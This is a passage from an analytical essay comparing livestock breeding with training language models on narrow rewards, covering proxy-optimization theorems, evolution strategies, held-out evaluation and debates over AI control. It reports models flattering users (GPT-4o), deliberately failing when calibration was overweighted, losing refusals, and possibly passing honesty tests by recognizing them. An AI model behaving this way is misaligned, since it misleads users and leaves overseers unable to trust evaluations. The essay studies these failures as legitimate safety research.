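| Caged hens | Each hen's own eggs | Harm to cage-mates | Not measured directly | Farmers, who trim beaks | Scoring whole cages |
| InstructGPT | Human preference | Reading and translation | Fell | OpenAI's researchers | Training on ordinary text as well |
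| Right-or-wrong rewards | Correct answers | Abstention | Fell to almost zero | Researchers | Rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable questions |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | Correct answers | Calibration | Mixed | Researchers | Scoring stated confidence |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Human approval or easy tests | How easily people spot errors | Worsened | Researchers | Rewarding true correctness |
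| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Frankness | Fell | OpenAI, after release | Restoring the previous version |
| Absolute Zero | Solving self-made coding tasks | Refusing harmful requests | Fell | Researchers outside the developing team | Brief safety training; partial recovery |

It is tempting to read down the fourth column and conclude that language models will go the way of the broiler. That argument needs five premises:

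1. Selecting on one trait also moves the traits correlated with it.
2. Those movements are often harmful.
3. Training a model on a score is selection in the relevant sense.
4. Calibration, honesty and robustness are negatively correlated with narrow scores.
5. Nobody measures these properties.

If all five hold, repeated training on a narrow score will degrade calibration, honesty and robustness without anyone noticing.

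### Correlated traits and harmful changes

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, given the covariance identity. But it doesn't specify the direction or size of the change, and a correlation measured at the start may not last. In the high-protein corn, oil stayed level for 70 generations even though a small positive correlation should have raised it.

Premise 2 has a good explanation in animals. Natural selection had worked on the ancestors of chickens and cows for millions of years, so their bones, hearts and appetites were fairly well matched. When a trait is near its best value, a small change does little harm and a large one does a lot. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from that value, a change three times as large does nine times the harm. The change in broilers was very large, since at 56 days the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds.

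The explanation has limits even in biology. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, which are not always what a farmer wants. The damaged gene in the low-protein corn, for example, turned out to help yield.

A pretrained model's probabilities are comparable to an animal's well-matched organs because they also result from a long process of tuning, though for predicting text. GPT-4 was so well calibrated after pretraining that almost any large change was likely to make its calibration worse, and post-training did make it worse. By contrast, the confidence Qwen2.5-7B stated in words was already badly off before Damani and colleagues trained it, which left plenty of room for improvement.

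Pretraining tunes a model even less for honesty and refusals. Its training text includes lies and instructions for crimes, and a model that predicts text well must be able to reproduce both. GPT-3 did poorly on TruthfulQA, and preference training made its answers much more truthful. A model therefore has little of either quality to lose until developers train it to be truthful and to refuse dangerous requests, so premise 2 fits further training of a finished chat model better than the first training of a pretrained one.

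### Competition for a fixed total

Resource allocation theory gives a second reason to expect harm in animals, because growth and health draw on the same energy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a comparable result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a robot that works toward an incomplete goal.

In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so lowering one always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximizes a proxy for utility that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

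The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an ignored attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The second theorem gives the condition under which this is always costly. Take the set of states that are possible and have a utility of at least u:

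$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}.$$

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as an attribute the proxy ignores can fall low enough. Compactness here roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the set is not compact for some u, this result is not guaranteed. The set is compact if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

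Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the robot maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources toward them, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. It stops there because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources, since their squares count toward the limit. The theorem's stronger conclusion needs a constraint without that feature.

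A network with a fixed number of weights has limited capacity, but it doesn't clearly meet the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem assumes that lowering an ignored property frees something that can raise the score. Weight averaging improved every score of the two Zephyr models at once, so those networks were not at a limit where one property had to get worse for another to improve. The theorem also assumes that the robot raises the proxy as high as possible, whereas trainers stop early or add a penalty. Many properties of a model can also only get so bad. Calibration error, for example, can't exceed 100 percentage points.

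Probability is a better match for the shared resource than the number of weights. On any question, a model's probabilities of attempting an answer and abstaining add up to one, much as the components of a corn kernel add up to 100%. Abstention is an attribute that a right-or-wrong reward does not measure, and in Shi and colleagues' models its probability fell roughly to zero, the lowest it can go. Calibration and accuracy don't have to add up to a fixed total, which may be why they can improve together.

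The same work offers two remedies. If the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in utility. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages all changes in what the model writes on training prompts without knowing which ones matter. The other remedy is to replace the proxy at intervals, each time scoring the attributes with the highest

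$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent. In the feed, this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the person should score revenue and engagement until they reach 5 and then stop or change the score. Dairy breeders did something similar when they added fertility.

The guarantee for changing the proxy depends on the assumption that the robot never lowers an ignored attribute unless this helps a scored one. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Much of the alignment tax violates it, because the models lost abilities without becoming any safer or more popular. Gentler training prevented that kind of waste, which revising the score would not have done.

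### Random variation and gradient updates

Premise 3 holds exactly for the ideal form of reinforcement learning, but real training changes weights that all prompts share. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, suggests a strict test for comparisons like this one. Pope argues that if we know the mechanism behind a biological event and AI development lacks that mechanism, the event is no evidence about AI. Pope was criticizing a different comparison, which uses human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI abilities.

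Some of the harms seen in breeding have no counterpart in language models. Broilers get heart failure when their muscle outgrows their lungs, and nothing in a language model corresponds to that. Inbreeding has no counterpart either, because it comes from mating relatives. A model trained on its own output can lose variety in its answers, but for different reasons. Other causes of harm are common to both cases. One weight can affect two behaviours, much as one gene can affect two traits, and both breeders and AI developers can use a score that takes no account of damage.

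The largest difference is where the changes come from. A breeder has to choose among animals that differ at random in thousands of ways, and takes the rest of an animal's genes along with the wanted ones. Gradient training calculates which way to move each weight to raise the score. Researchers can test how much this matters by using evolution strategies, a training method that replaces the calculation with random variation. At each step, it makes N copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of copy i, scores the copies, and updates the original:

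$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here α is the step size and $Z_i$ is the copy's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The model moves toward the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below average.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle. Evolution strategies, which use random variation, reached 53.0% accuracy, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient method, reached 56.4%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the evolution strategies model fell about 10% from its best result, while the GRPO model stayed stable. The evolution strategies model's weights had also moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model's. The comparison covers one small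 model and one ability it had before this training.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports more mixed results from training a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, with no KL penalty.

| | Before | Evolution strategies | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
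| Distance the weights moved | 0 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

Hoy and colleagues explain the difference in distance as a random walk. Most directions in the weights barely affect the task, so the scores say almost nothing about them and the noise builds up. For d weights and T steps, the expected distance is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}.$$

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), this gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was noise. More copies would reduce the noise, just as a larger breeding population reduces random changes in gene frequencies.

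In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, the puzzle score had almost stopped rising by step 200, but the older ability kept declining. It seems to have declined because training did not maintain it, rather than because it was traded for a higher score. Gradient training avoids most of that drift, which is a reason to expect less damage to unmeasured qualities than in breeding.

Moving a model's weights only a short way offers less protection against trade-offs. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model the same distance in different directions, the gradient method's direction harmed general abilities more than a random direction or the one evolution strategies took. The gradient method did little harm in training because it moved the weights only a short way. Neither experiment tested calibration, honesty or refusals, so they don't show whether a short move can damage those.

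### Copies, checkpoints and speed

Most of the other differences also favour the trainer. The University of Illinois lost its original corn when faculty threw out the seed, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model at any point and return to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Exact copies also allow cleaner experiments, because two runs can start from the same model and differ only in the reward. The poultry researchers had to compare modern birds with an old strain that was not their direct ancestor.

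Breeders have nothing quite like the KL penalty. A selection index can hold a listed trait steady, but breeders can't change a flock's weight while keeping the birds like their grandparents in every other way. AI trainers often leave the penalty out, however, so their advantage over breeders is partly theoretical.

Models are also far faster to test. A bull is about four years old before his first daughters provide fertility records, while a model can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon. But training is also fast, which partly cancels this advantage. Corn took a century to pass through 100 generations, while Huang and colleagues' most damaging safety training took about ten minutes. A team that tests once a month could find the damage only after the decline was over.

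### Breeding or evolution

Whether training resembles breeding also matters to the argument about how hard it will be to control advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. They argue that an AI might end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for, just as humans invented contraception even though evolution shaped them only for reproduction.

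Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to this comparison in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that developers shape training deliberately, which makes animal breeding a better comparison and the conclusion "much more tentative". If someone bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to have those traits at least across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that with careful breeders, the process might fail only at abilities far beyond those of today's humans.

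The LessWrong forum post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding gives reason for hope about AI training. Breeders and AI developers both choose the environment as well as the score. Dogs have become well suited to life with people, and many breeds hardly ever attack without provocation. The post argues that gradient training should do better still because it adjusts every weight and can give a model concepts, such as human welfare, that no genome could encode.

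The author also has doubts. A superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners it liked better. A model can have the concept of human welfare without acting on it, and developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, such as flattery. Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly, with no obvious parallel in people. The author ends by recommending experiments over analogies.

One reply from those who prefer the evolution comparison is that breeders start from a familiar animal and can't change it very much, while a model can vary in ways that nobody thinks to check. Tigers evolved bright orange coats because their prey can't tell orange from green, so they are hidden from deer but conspicuous to humans. Breeding can also harm traits that breeders don't select for, as in pugs, which have the faces breeders wanted but have trouble breathing. Critics of this reply say that neural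 networks favour simple solutions, so even if many strange models would pass a test, training isn't necessarily likely to find one.

Another reply is that a powerful AI would gain options after training that it never had during training, and developers can't convincingly test how it would behave with them. Human desires similarly served reproduction well until technology offered other ways to satisfy them, but dog breeding has no such stage. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, adds that a system can understand friendliness well enough to imitate it without being friendly.

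*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a related distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, argued earlier that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that the case for expecting AI to evolve a drive for dominance is not compelling as it stands. Boudry's 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, again argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

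For unmeasured properties, though, broiler chickens are a more relevant comparison than dogs. Breeders controlled which birds reproduced, what they ate and how they lived, and still produced lame birds. Dogs are friendly because people cared about friendliness and could recognize it when choosing which dogs to keep. The breeding comparison therefore supports optimism about the qualities a score measures, but much less about those it leaves out. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarizing work by Müller and colleagues, warns that selecting AI for higher benchmark results may itself weaken alignment.

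### The sign of the correlation and the lack of measurement

Premise 4 is the weakest. A score's narrowness does not by itself make it correlate negatively with other properties. Abstention falls under a right-or-wrong reward because guessing can earn the reward, but it rose sharply when Gao and colleagues subtracted a point for wrong answers. Calibration worsened in one family of models and improved in another. Honesty declines most when misleading answers can earn the reward. In Wu and colleagues' loops, the same answer key led to both losses and gains on unfamiliar algebra.

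A defender could make the weaker claim that optimization degrades only some of the many properties the score ignores. If each of 20 such properties independently had a 10% chance of serious damage, the chance that at least one would suffer it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That is a reason to test widely, but not a reason to expect calibration, honesty and robustness in particular to decline.

Premise 5 is false as stated, since someone noticed every loss in the table, though the table can't include losses that nobody has found. Those who noticed often lacked a reason to act, because farmers could sell lame birds and users gave the flattering GPT-4o good ratings. It is more defensible to say that measuring a loss often has no influence on which animals breed or which model a company releases. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception.

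### Tests kept out of training

Measuring the neglected property and adding it to the score worked for fertility and for stated confidence, but it also turns the measurement into a target. For example, Tan and colleagues' models learned to fail on purpose when calibration counted too heavily. Developers therefore need some held-out tests, which never enter the reward.

A held-out test needs a different grading method as well as secret questions. If a checker accepts any answer containing "Certainly", it will accept such answers to new questions too. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o on real users had this weakness because both the trial and the reward used thumbs-up ratings.

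A test can also become a target if the team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model each give honest answers to 80% of the kind of questions on a 400-question test. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above its true rate on average. The team needs a second test, which it didn't use to make the choice, to find out how honest that version is. It also needs a new test if a model fails and the team fixes the problem by training on similar questions, because the old test no longer counts as held out.

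Held-out tests are good at detecting changes in a behaviour that someone has thought to define, including changes that shared weights cause on prompts far from the training tasks. Larger tests can detect smaller changes. If two versions each answer a fresh sample of 400 questions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 5 points. With 3,000 questions each, that shrinks to about 2. A loss of half a point per round would be too small to detect from one round to the next, but after ten rounds, comparing the latest version with the original on the larger test would probably reveal it.

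A held-out test can't detect a loss in a property that nobody thought to test, and it can't reliably predict behaviour in situations unlike the test. A good result also doesn't show why the model behaved well. Christiano accepts that, at some level of ability, systems with very different motivations could all perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Such a system could pass an honesty test for the same reason if it recognized the test. Christiano thinks researchers can study this problem in advance, but adding more questions of the same kind to the test would not reveal it.
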